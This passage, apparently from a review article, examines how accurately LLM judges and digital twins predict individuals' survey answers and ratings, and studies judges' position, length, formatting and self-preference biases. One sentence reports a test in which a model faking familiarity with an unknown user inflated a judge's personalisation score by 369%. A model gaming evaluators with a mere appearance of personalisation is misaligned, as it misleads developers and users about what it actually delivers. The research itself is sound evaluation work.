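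The statements contained much more information than the models used. Jiang and colleagues raised accuracy to 73.7% by finding the survey respondents whose answers most resembled the target person's and taking their majority view. A small Llama model went from 54.3% to 74.7% after training on other people's answers, with no more information about the target person than before. GPT-4o had the same 200 statements, so the missing information was which opinions tend to go together in the population.

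When the possible answers were more finely graded, for example "very secure" and "quite secure", GPT-4o was more accurate with demographics (40.7%) than with 200 statements (35.6%). Always choosing the most common answer was right 48.7% of the time, and the trained model was right 60.6% of the time. A model may be able to predict a person's general outlook but not how strongly they express it.

### Interviews and normalised accuracy

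*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that detailed information helps. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for two hours each, following the protocol of a social science study, the American Voices Project. The participants also completed surveys and behavioural experiments. The researchers then had language models predict each participant's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The November 2026 version of the paper compares several kinds of information about the same people.

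| Information about the participant | Accuracy | Share of repeat consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Model also trained on other participants' data | 75.2% | 95% |
| Participant's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% |

The last column shows normalised accuracy, which is the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which participants repeated their own answers. For the interview, it is $69.4/79.5 = 87\%$. An early version of this work became known for a normalised accuracy of 85%, the figure cited in *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025).

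Normalising makes sense because a model shouldn't be penalised for failing to predict answers that the person would change. But the 87% is the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers, not the share of answers it got right. A perfect model would score above 100%, because it would match people's answers more often than they repeat them. If every question had two options and people repeated 79.5% of their answers, a perfect model could get at most about 88% right, or 111% after normalising. Many survey questions have more options, so this is only a rough guide.

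Normalised accuracy also gives credit for answers that need no personal information. The demographic simulation already scores 76%. A more demanding measure asks how much of the distance between demographics and repeat consistency the additional information covers. For the interview, this is

$$\frac{69.4-60.4}{79.5-60.4} \approx 47\%,$$

and for the interview and surveys together it is about 65%. These are still substantial improvements. They support the hypothesis that models predict individuals poorly from demographics because they lack information, at least for attitudes that people hold steadily.

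Park and colleagues found that interviews and surveys improved predictions of personality traits but not of choices in economic games played for real money. Interviews and surveys were equally useful on their own, so a developer may learn as much from a well-chosen questionnaire as from a conversation.

### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that uses data about a real person to answer as that person. Toubia and colleagues created a public dataset for building and testing digital twins. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about demographics, personality, reasoning, money and purchases, in four survey rounds that took about two and a half hours in total. The final round repeated a pricing study and classic experiments on biases in judgement, to measure how consistently people answered the same questions.

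They scored a numerical answer by how close it came to the correct one:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|\text{prediction} - \text{answer}|}{\text{range of the scale}}.$$

On a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 when the person answered 5 scores $1 - 1/6 = 83\%$. People scored 81.7% against their own earlier answers. The twins scored about 72%, which is 88% of the score people achieved.

This looks much like the interview result, but a larger test was less favourable. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited people from the same sample to take part in 19 further studies, which measured 164 outcomes ranging from news sharing to job applications. Many of the studies used new material that could not have been in the models' training data. The researchers compared twins given all the earlier answers with simulations given less information.

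| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| Demographics only | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |

The twins were only 1.4 points more accurate than a model with no personal information, and not significantly more accurate than one with 14 demographic facts. The twins' normalised accuracy alone would have hidden this. If people had repeated these answers as consistently as in the earlier dataset, normalised accuracy would have been about 92% for the twins, 90% for the model with no personal information and 77% for random answers.

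The twins do slightly better when judged by correlation. For each outcome, the correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers, and full information raised the average from 0.15 to 0.20. On a yes-or-no question that divides both people and predictions evenly, a correlation of $r$ corresponds to an accuracy of $(1+r)/2$, so this increase would raise accuracy from about 57% to 60%. The additional answers carried some information about individuals, but not much for these questions.

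Peng and colleagues note that the interview study reported much higher correlations, which it computed for each participant across questions. Such a correlation can be high even when the predictions contain no information specific to the individual. Suppose everyone likes chocolate and nobody likes liver. A model that predicts a high rating for chocolate and a low one for liver, identical for every participant, will correlate strongly with each person's ratings across foods, but it can't predict who likes chocolate more than others do.

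Two of these researchers, Peng and Toubia, have since built a platform for running surveys on digital twins. In *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026), they call the twins' predictive record so far "mixed".

The two sets of results probably differ for several reasons. Life interviews and answers to other surveys have more in common with the attitudes measured in a general survey than with reactions to an unfamiliar hiring algorithm. Partial credit also narrows the differences between scores, because a model that always answers near the middle of a scale is never far wrong. Peng and colleagues add that the interview data are not public, so outsiders cannot check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

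### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

| Study | Information per person | What the model predicts | Without it | With it | Another reference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, harmlessness | 8 verdicts with spoken reasons | One of three verdicts on two replies | 48.2% | 58.1% | About 50%: person's most frequent verdict |
| SynthesizeMe, PRISM | Selected past choices | Choice between two replies, contested pairs only | 54.4% | 57.8% | 63.5%: reward model trained on all users |
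| Jiang and colleagues | 200 statements | Survey answers, grouped | 54.8% | 63.5% | 65.0%: most common answer |
| Park and colleagues | Two-hour interview | Survey answers | 60.4% (demographics) | 69.4% | 79.5%: person's repeated answers |
| Peng and colleagues | Answers to over 500 questions | Answers in new experiments, with partial credit | 73.4% | 74.8% | 62.9%: random answers |

The digital twins have the highest accuracy in the table and the smallest gain from personal information. Their score is high because an answer close to the correct one earns most of the credit, so even random answers score 62.9%. A score of 58.1% is a better result with three possible verdicts than it would be with two replies to choose between. The PRISM scores are low partly because the researchers removed the easy pairs.

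Gains in accuracy are easier to compare than raw accuracies, but the studies measured them from different baselines. The baseline for He and colleagues was a judge that almost never answered "neutral", so a judge could improve by learning to use that option. Park and colleagues compared against predictions from demographics, which had already raised accuracy in some of the other studies. The methods also differ in how much data they need from each person. Eight verdicts with spoken reasons take under an hour, while the interviews and the large survey took over two. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that researchers had to collect the interview and survey data specially. Past choices between chatbot replies, by contrast, accumulate as people use a product.

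Comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies because the people, questions and scoring stay the same. Within studies, predictions were better with a person's own verdicts than with someone else's, with spoken reasons than with interface logs, and with past choices than with demographics. Interviews were also better than demographics for predicting survey attitudes. None of these researchers tested whether a two-hour interview helps a judge predict which chatbot reply someone will choose. The twins' results suggest that even a large amount of information may be of little use for that purpose if it concerns other matters.

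The hypothesis that judges mainly lack information about the person also leaves out their need to know how past choices relate to later ones. In the values study, training on other people's answers raised the small model's accuracy by 20 points. In the interview study, the model trained on other participants' data beat the best untrained simulation by 2.4 points. A judge that knows Maria chose the short answer five times still has to infer her next choice from that, and records of what similar people chose next can provide a basis for the inference. A company with many users has such records, but a developer with a handful of test users would have to rely on the model's assumptions about which tastes go together.

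## Tests against the ratings of people using a system

LLM judges have mostly done poorly when researchers compared them with people rating their own experience. There are few such studies, though, and some that appear to use users' own ratings actually use labels from outside annotators.

### A research assistant that passed its automatic tests

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don’t Know What You Want*, built MyScholarQA, a tool that writes reports on the scientific literature adapted to the reader. It reads papers a researcher chooses and infers a profile of what the researcher knows, how they work and write, what they believe and whom they write for. When the researcher asks a question, the tool proposes actions, such as searching for a related topic or leaving out definitions the researcher already knows. The researcher approves or edits these actions, and the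 tool writes the report accordingly.

The team first tested MyScholarQA in the usual way, with simulated users and LLM judges. They used more than ten measures, including whether the profile was accurate and whether the report followed the approved actions. The tool beat its competitors on citations and on following personalised actions. On samples of 30 to 50 outputs, the judges agreed with one of the researchers 88% of the time about whether profile statements were accurate and 86% of the time about whether a report had carried out an action.

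The team then hired 21 computer scientists, all regular users of similar tools, for 90-minute sessions. Each brought five papers that represented their interests and three questions they wanted answered. They spent about 45 minutes checking their profiles, then rated the proposed actions and the reports while thinking aloud. They were satisfied in 73% of their 1,044 judgements. A member of the team sorted the complaints into twenty kinds, of which nine were common.

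| Output | Common fault | Share of complaints about that output |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Uses terms or details that don't fit the person's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | Applies to the person in general what is true of only some papers | 17.9% |
| Profile | Presents a convention of the field as a personal trait | 12.8% |
| Profile | Draws a false contrast, such as "X, not Y" for someone who is Y | 12.2% |
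| Action | Is too narrow | 43.8% |
| Action | Strays from the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Is too vague to be informative | 38.0% |
| Report | Has the wrong style or format | 25.3% |
| Report | Ignores part of an action | 22.8% |

A profile might correctly state, for example, that someone lists their contributions in their papers, but most computer scientists do this, so the statement doesn't help the tool adapt to that person. An action that restricts the search to one method may match a person's past work but exclude the papers they hoped to find. A report can be correct and well cited but lack the bullet points the reader wanted.

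The automatic measures had revealed none of these faults. Most of them covered other things. One tested whether reports followed the approved actions, but participants also expected the tool to meet requirements that those actions only implied.

### Whether a judge could have found the faults

Balepur and colleagues next tested four LLM judges on each of the nine faults. They matched each output that a participant had disliked because of that fault with two outputs that the same participant had liked, and the judges predicted whether the participant would be satisfied. The judges saw the same papers, actions and highlighted passages as the participant, along with a definition of the fault and six solved examples.

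Users liked two of every three outputs, so a program that always answered "satisfied" would be right about 67% of the time. No judge did significantly better than this majority-class baseline on any of the nine faults. Neither giving the judges three examples instead of none nor removing the definitions made much difference.

The test was deliberately difficult. One of the two liked outputs was always the one most similar in style to the disliked output, so a judge could not succeed by recognising generally bad writing. The test was also small, with between about 54 and 129 items for each fault, judging from the published percentages. To score significantly above 67%, a judge would have needed roughly 80% on the smallest set and 74% on the largest, even before the researchers' correction for multiple comparisons. The test could therefore have missed a judge with some skill.

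All four judges were ordinary models given a prompt, and the researchers suggest that a model trained on real users' reactions might do better. The participants were computer scientists using a single tool. The result is a good reason not to replace such interviews with a prompted judge, but it is weak evidence about what a trained judge could learn.

Few researchers run such interviews. Balepur and colleagues examined 31 papers on personalisation from the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading venue for language technology. They counted 17 that used LLM judges in the main text and 18 in the appendix, and only ten of these checked whether the judges were reliable. Two of the 31 papers reported studies with real users, one with eight participants and the other with satisfaction ratings from 1,233 users of a service that recommends scientific papers. The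 survey covered only papers with "personalized" or "personalization" in the title, so it may have missed other user studies.

### Individual rankings on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has far more first-person labels than any interview study. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used them to examine whether individual visitors rank language models the same way the whole crowd does. They did not test an LLM judge, but their question matters for one because a judge that reproduces the overall ranking can't be used to choose a model for a particular person if individual rankings have little in common with it.

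Of the 13,383 visitors in a public dataset from 2023, 115 had voted at least 25 times. These people had each asked from 25 to 380 different questions, with an average of 59. The researchers ranked the models separately for each person and measured how strongly each ranking correlated with the overall one.

The correlations depended heavily on the rating method. With Elo ratings, which are updated after each vote, the average was 0.43, and about 70% of users had correlations below 0.5. With the Bradley-Terry model, which fits all of a person's votes at once, the average was 0.04, and 57% of users had correlations below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

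Both figures come from the same votes, so differences in taste can't explain the gap between them. Sparse data probably explains much of the lower figure. The dataset contains 20 models, so 59 votes give each model about six comparisons, and 25 votes give it two or three. The standard Bradley-Terry fit can't assign a finite strength to a model that wins all of its few comparisons, and one unusual vote can move a model far up or down the ranking. Elo is less sensitive because every model starts with the same rating and a single vote moves a rating by at most 32 points.

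A correlation near zero is also hard to reconcile with GPT-4's 87% agreement with Arena votes when ties were excluded, since GPT-4 knew nothing about the voters. The 115 active users may differ from other visitors, but probably not by enough to explain this. With only a few dozen votes each, random variation would make even a typical person's ranking differ from the overall one, so the true correlation is probably higher than 0.43. Splitting each person's votes in half and comparing the two rankings would show how much of their difference from the overall ranking is stable.

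Some stable differences between people's ratings may also have little to do with taste. A programmer may rank the best coding model first because it answers programming questions better, and most other people would prefer the same answers. A judge could account for this difference by reading the questions, without a profile of the programmer.

Gârbacea and colleagues found that the topics and style of a person's questions helped predict their ranking. Using this information reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley-Terry, compared with assuming that everyone has average ratings. But they tested the predictions on only 18 users and chose the model designs that worked best on those same users, so the improvement would probably be smaller for new users.

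### Participants' ratings of their own conversations

Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, compared LLM judges' ratings with people's reports on conversations they had just had. The conversations came from CANDOR, a collection of recordings in which pairs of strangers talked for at least 25 minutes and then answered a survey about how enjoyable and successful the conversation had been. Both speakers were human, so this is not a test of chatbots, but the ratings came from the people who had the conversations.

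The researchers combined the survey answers into one success score for each of 1,636 conversations. Four open models scored the conversations from the audio or the transcript. The best correlation with the participants' scores was only 0.32.

| | Best judge | Always choosing the longer transcript |
|---|---|---|
| One very successful and one unsuccessful conversation | 94.3% | 83.2% |
| 1,000 more typical pairs | 66.4% | 61.3% |

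As with general verdicts, the judges did well when the difference was large. On more typical pairs, they were only about five points better than a program that ignored what people had talked about. Even these pairs left out the closest cases, because the two success scores in each pair had to differ by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The judges were small models, so stronger ones might do better. The study also did not compare the judges with people who listened to the recordings, so it is hard to know how much of a participant's enjoyment an outsider can detect. Polite strangers may sound similar whether or not they are enjoying themselves.

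A second test suggests that the judges themselves were part of the problem. Züfle and colleagues collected 200 calls in which someone booked or changed a flight with an AI system or a human agent, and outside raters compared how well the agents had done the task. The judges therefore did not have to guess anyone's private experience. A rater agreed with the others 84.2% of the time, while the best judge did so 64.7% of the time, about the same as always choosing the shorter call.

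### Annotators who rated for someone else

The ratings in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026; a different team from the one behind *Diverging Preferences*) came from three paid annotators, not from the users whose information was used to personalise the answers. A language model inferred facts about each user from real conversations in a public collection of chatbot logs, and the annotators rated personalised answers with those facts in mind. The new requests came from another dataset, so the users had neither made the requests nor seen the answers. These are third-person labels, like the student verdicts that Li and colleagues collected for URS Bench.

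The annotators saw one answer that used the facts and one that did not. For each fact, they rated their preference between the two answers from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral. In 54.6% of cases, they rated the personalised answer no better than the generic one. Their average rating was 3.18, while the averages of five LLM judges ranged from 3.41 to 4.02, so a developer relying on the judges would have overestimated the benefit of personalisation.

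The judges' ratings correlated only 0.11 to 0.38 with the annotators' average. But the annotators correlated only 0.33 with one another, so the best judges were not clearly worse than a person at this task. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest correlation, but it also gave by far the highest scores and greatly overstated how much personalisation had helped.

The annotators and models disagreed more clearly about which facts should affect an answer. Each annotator judged about 20% of the facts relevant to a given request, while the models judged 40% to 60% relevant. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.43 among the annotators and 0.60 among the models, but only 0.30 between annotators and models. In one example, a small model judged a user's creativity relevant to a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music. Its stated reason was that a creative person might want more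 examples.

The facts inferred about users were often doubtful, and annotators questioned or rejected many more of those from real conversations than from simulated ones. The most common problem was a general conclusion drawn from a single event, such as deciding that someone was learning French because they had asked for one translation. Tests with simulated users make inferring facts look easier than it is, because the creators of these users often write conversations around a fixed set of traits.

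Some judges also rewarded answers for mentioning the user's traits openly, as in "Given your interest in machine learning". The annotators hardly cared whether an answer did this, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked it down. *APM* (2026) tested a model that was told to write as if it knew the user well but was given no information about them. This appearance of personalisation raised the judge's score on one personalisation criterion by 369%. A real user would be much more likely than the judge to notice that the system knew nothing about them.

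### What users can tell researchers, and when

People who use a system for their own work can apply standards they have never written down. One MyScholarQA participant said that choosing among the proposed actions let them do what they "cannot express in a perfect way". Other participants objected to profile statements that were accurate but described parts of their work that did not matter to them. A judge with the same papers could check whether a statement was true, but could not tell from the papers how much the person cared about it.

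Users also have something at stake, although less in a paid interview than in ordinary work. Someone who needs a report for a current project will notice a missing topic that an annotator has no reason to look for.

Feedback from users can make a language model a much more useful judge if it guides the choice of model and prompt. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) describe how Microsoft's search engine Bing collected careful feedback from real searchers on whether results had met their needs, then used it to choose a model and prompt that matched the searchers' answers. The resulting judge agreed with searchers better than any group of human labellers they studied, including trained ones. This is the best evidence here that a language model can predict users' ratings more accurately than other people can. However,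 small changes in the prompt's wording affected accuracy unpredictably, and whether a web page answers a query is a narrower question than whether a long report suits its reader.

Users' ratings also have weaknesses. The 1,044 judgements of MyScholarQA came from only 21 people, so a few demanding participants could have changed the 73% considerably. Participants also rated the reports before they could use them in their research. Some expected the tool to save them time, but nobody checked later whether it had. Trust also influenced their ratings of proposed actions, as one person avoided complicated actions until the tool had handled simple ones.

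People can be poor judges of what will help them. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 126 people solve maths and trivia questions with step-by-step plans written by language models. Before each question, participants said which of two plans they expected to help more, then received one of the two at random. They were about as fast and accurate with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen. For one maths question, everyone rejected a correct plan with an unnecessary last step and chose a neatly structured plan that led to a wrong answer.

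| | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' majority choice was the more helpful plan | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o's choice was the more helpful plan | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o's choice matched the users' majority choice | 67.3% | 68.7% |

GPT-4o was better at predicting which plan users would choose than which plan would help them. A judge that matched the users' choices perfectly would have been slightly worse at finding the helpful plan. The users chose before trying either plan, so ratings given after use may be more informative.

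A similar gap appears with outside raters. In *GAUGE* (2026), two LLM judges had correlations of 0.83 and 0.85 with annotators' ratings of how satisfying an AI agent's conversations were, close to the highest possible given how much the annotators agreed with each other. But the annotators' satisfaction did not predict whether the agent succeeded at its task. Of the conversations they found satisfying, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of all the conversations.

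A person's rating of a system partly reflects what they expected, even after they have used it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people complete three tasks with a language model after reading a description that matched, overstated or understated its ability. People who read the overstated description began with a higher opinion of the model. The gap narrowed with use but did not close, even though the description had no effect on the quality of their work. A judge that reads only the conversation has no access to what the person was told beforehand, so it will miss some of the variation in ratings however well it assesses the answers.

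Users' expectations also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes that called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. People who kept voting became harsher, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. Among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, however, the stronger model's share stayed the same. A judge that matched users' standards for an acceptable answer in 2023 would therefore have been too lenient a year later, though it could still have chosen accurately between two answers.

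## Experiments on the biases of language-model judges

When a judge and a person disagree, an agreement rate can't show whether their preferences differ or the judge reacted to something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers. To find out, researchers change only one feature and check whether the verdict changes. The best current judges spot wrong answers far better than GPT-4-class judges did. But when two answers are close in quality, many judges still choose based on position, length or formatting. People have some of the same biases, so correcting one can make a judge more accurate but lower its agreement with human raters.

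### Position

Zheng and colleagues tested for position bias with pairs of nearly equal answers. GPT-3.5 answered each first-turn MT-bench question twice, and three language-model judges compared the answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65.0% of cases.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
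| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

The test is harsh because even a person could not always tell the answers apart, although the judges could declare a tie. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants, Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in only 11.2% of cases and the second in 28.7%, so its earlier preference for the first answer apparently came more from the name "Assistant A" than from the answer's position.

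The usual remedy is to run the comparison in both orders. Suppose a judge compares Maria's two recipes twice, first with the short one as A and then with the detailed one as A.

| Verdict with the short recipe as A | Verdict with the detailed recipe as A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | The short recipe wins |
| B | A | The detailed recipe wins |
| A | A | The judge followed first place, so the result is a tie |
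| B | B | The judge followed second place, so the result is a tie |

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls and leaves fewer comparisons with a winner. A cheaper method is to judge each pair once in a random order. Over many comparisons, a preference for the first answer helps both systems equally, but any single verdict may still depend on the order. Zheng and colleagues also put three example judgments in GPT-4's prompt. Its consistency rose to 77.5%, but the longer prompts cost four times as much, and they warned that a more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate.

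Newer judges vary widely in how much the order of the answers affects their verdicts. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on MT-bench in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. This gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small open model Qwen 3 8B. A judge that favours the first answer on some pairs and the second on others can score near zero on this measure, so the researchers also counted how often 16 of the judges changed their verdict when the order was swapped. The median judge changed 9% of its verdicts on MT-bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder test of whether judges can recognise correct answers.

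Running the same prompt again does not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts every time, because it favoured the same position on every run.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, calls position bias negligible in five models from 2024 and 2025. That conclusion rests on pairs of identical answers, a test that even the judges of 2023 passed by always declaring a tie. Position bias is harder to avoid when the answers are similar but not identical. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four language models write summaries of about the same length for 200 Guardian science articles. Four judges, one of which was also a summariser, then had to pick the better summary in each pair. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed 24% to 53% of the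 verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt.

The layout of the prompt partly determined which position the judges favoured. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second for 1%. When the article came after the summaries, it picked the first for 7% and the second for 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. A developer therefore can't look up a judge's position bias once and apply the same correction everywhere. Claude Haiku 4.5 had little position bias on MT-bench in Norman and colleagues' test, but in *BayesJudge* (2026) it picked the second news summary in both orders for 794 pairs and the first for one.

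Most reversals happen when the answers are close, as *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found with texts that teachers had compared for readability. In that study, the more consistent judges did not reliably produce the rankings closest to the teachers'.

Judging each pair of answers in both orders can be expensive when many answers are close. In *WARP* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 produced ties on 46% of items after order swapping, and DeepSeek v3.2 did so on 63% or 71%, depending on the setting. Some of these may be real ties, but for each one the developer pays for two calls and learns little about which answer is better.

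Zarei and colleagues tried to make the verdicts more stable. They had judges write an analysis of each summary, then compare the summaries on four qualities, such as informativeness and fluency, with "Equal" allowed as a verdict. The share of comparisons in which the order affected the verdict fell by 44% to 65%. But the judges named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, compared with 37% to 73% when they wrote the analysis but could not answer "Equal".

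Allowing judges to answer "Equal" to a simple request for the better summary often made their verdicts depend more on order. DeepSeek-V3.1 used the option in one of 1,200 pairs with the article first, yet the share of pairs affected by order rose from 53% to 70%. The study had no human verdicts, so it can't show whether the more stable judges also agreed more with people.

### Length

To test length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. A list of five items became a list of ten, with every point made twice. GPT-4 preferred the padded answer in 8.7% of cases, while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each did so in 91.3%.

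Such crude padding is rare in practice. A longer answer usually contains more information as well, which makes it hard to tell how much of its advantage comes from length alone. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tried to separate the two with a regression. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a baseline model. The regression predicts the judge's verdict from three things:

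$$P(m \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $m$ is the model under test, $b$ is the baseline, $x$ is the request, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The $\theta$ terms are the models' general strengths. In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference, and $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The $\tanh$ function levels off, so an extra paragraph matters less when an answer is already much longer than the other. The last term accounts for how hard the request is and how much that difficulty affects each model.

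After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average over all requests:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = 100 \cdot E_x\big[\sigma(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x)\big]$$

This estimates how often the same judge would have preferred the model if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. If two models are equally strong, $\phi_{m,b}$ is 1, and one answer is longer by one standard deviation, the regression gives the longer answer a $\sigma(\tanh 1) \approx 68\%$ chance of winning, compared with 50% when the length term is removed.

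To check the method, the researchers told models to answer as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo was also the baseline, so its rows compare its concise or detailed answers with its normal ones.

| | Concise | Normal | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, original win rate | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, original win rate | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
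| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

The correction removed most of the effect for GPT-4 Turbo but less of it for Claude 2.1, whose concise answers may have left out useful information. It also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models closer to Chatbot Arena's, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07).

The method takes little extra computation because it reuses existing verdicts, but it corrects a model's average rather than individual verdicts. It can also fail when a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, because the data then contain no comparisons at equal length and the regression must extrapolate. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this concern about a model whose answers had grown by an average of 1,883 characters during training.

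Some newer judges still favour longer answers. Soumik wrote 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so an unbiased judge should declare a tie. The score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The last column gives the same kind of score for formatting.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for the formatted answer |
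|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

When Soumik cut off an answer partway, all five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of pairs. But they differed in how they treated filler, and length alone did not explain their preferences.

Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between length and verdict on MT-bench was about 0.01 or less for all 21 judges, and they suggest that developers need no longer treat length bias as a main concern with standard pairwise prompts. But their judges included Llama 3.3 70B and both Gemini models, which clearly preferred padded answers in Soumik's test. Answers in ordinary pairs differ in more than length, so a correlation across them is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only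 the length.

Another remedy is to make the answers the same length before judging them. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, although the winner was on average 13 or 14 words longer than the loser. When a program checked the length of each summary and had it rewritten until it was within 10% of a target, the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, since a dozen extra words can hold another fact. Repeated rewriting also takes more computation, may change the content, and hides whether a system can choose a suitable length. If Maria wants a short recipe, making both recipes the same length removes the difference she cares about most.

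People favour longer answers too. Dubois and colleagues explain that AlpacaEval's creators originally didn't control for length because the human raters in their data had a similar bias. A judge with the same bias would match those raters better than one that ignored length. But the bias is more dangerous in a judge when developers optimise for its verdicts, because they can test thousands of ways to exploit it. Controlling for length mostly helped proprietary models, whose answers were often shorter. Open models trained on preference feedback fell furthest in rank, perhaps because their developers had learned to win with longer answers.

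### Formatting

Soumik's formatting test compared plain prose with the same content in Markdown, a simple code for headings, bold text and bullet points. Four of the five judges strongly preferred Markdown. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time, close to the annotators' average. The human figure is only a rough guide because it comes from this small sample.

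Converting every answer to plain text before judging would easily remove the cue, but it would also remove formatting that helps readers, such as numbered steps in a recipe. Formatting was a common source of disagreement between the MultiPref annotators, so some people would share the judges' preference for it.

Soumik also tried a more general remedy that gives the judge a scoring guide, has it reason step by step and shows it the answers in both orders, which takes twice as many calls. Agreement with human verdicts on MT-bench rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were smaller and not statistically significant.

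### Self-preference and authorship labels

A judge may often pick its own answers because they are better, so Zheng and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with those of human raters. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than the human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. But GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favoured some other models, and the researchers concluded that their data could not show whether the judges were biased towards their own answers.

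A judge may rate its own answers much higher than people do for several reasons. A judge that favours detailed answers will favour its own if they are detailed, but it will also favour detailed answers from any other writer. It may also identify correct answers that the human raters missed. A convincing test of self-preference has to hold quality constant and change only who wrote the answer, or who the judge identifies as its author.

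Two explanations from 2024 assume that judges' bias toward their own text is real. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges favour familiar text, meaning text with low perplexity, whose words the model can easily predict. Under this second explanation, a judge would also favour text from other sources if it was predictable enough, whether or not the judge could recognise its own writing.

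In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections from a fixed list instead of newly written text, so a judge could not favour its own wording. They gave ten models the same 200 one-sentence story ingredients, covering events, characters, settings and style. Each model chose the 20 it considered most useful for a story, and did this 30 times. The ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities. Each model's choices were still recognisable, since a simple classifier could identify which of the ten had made a selection 50.7% of the time.

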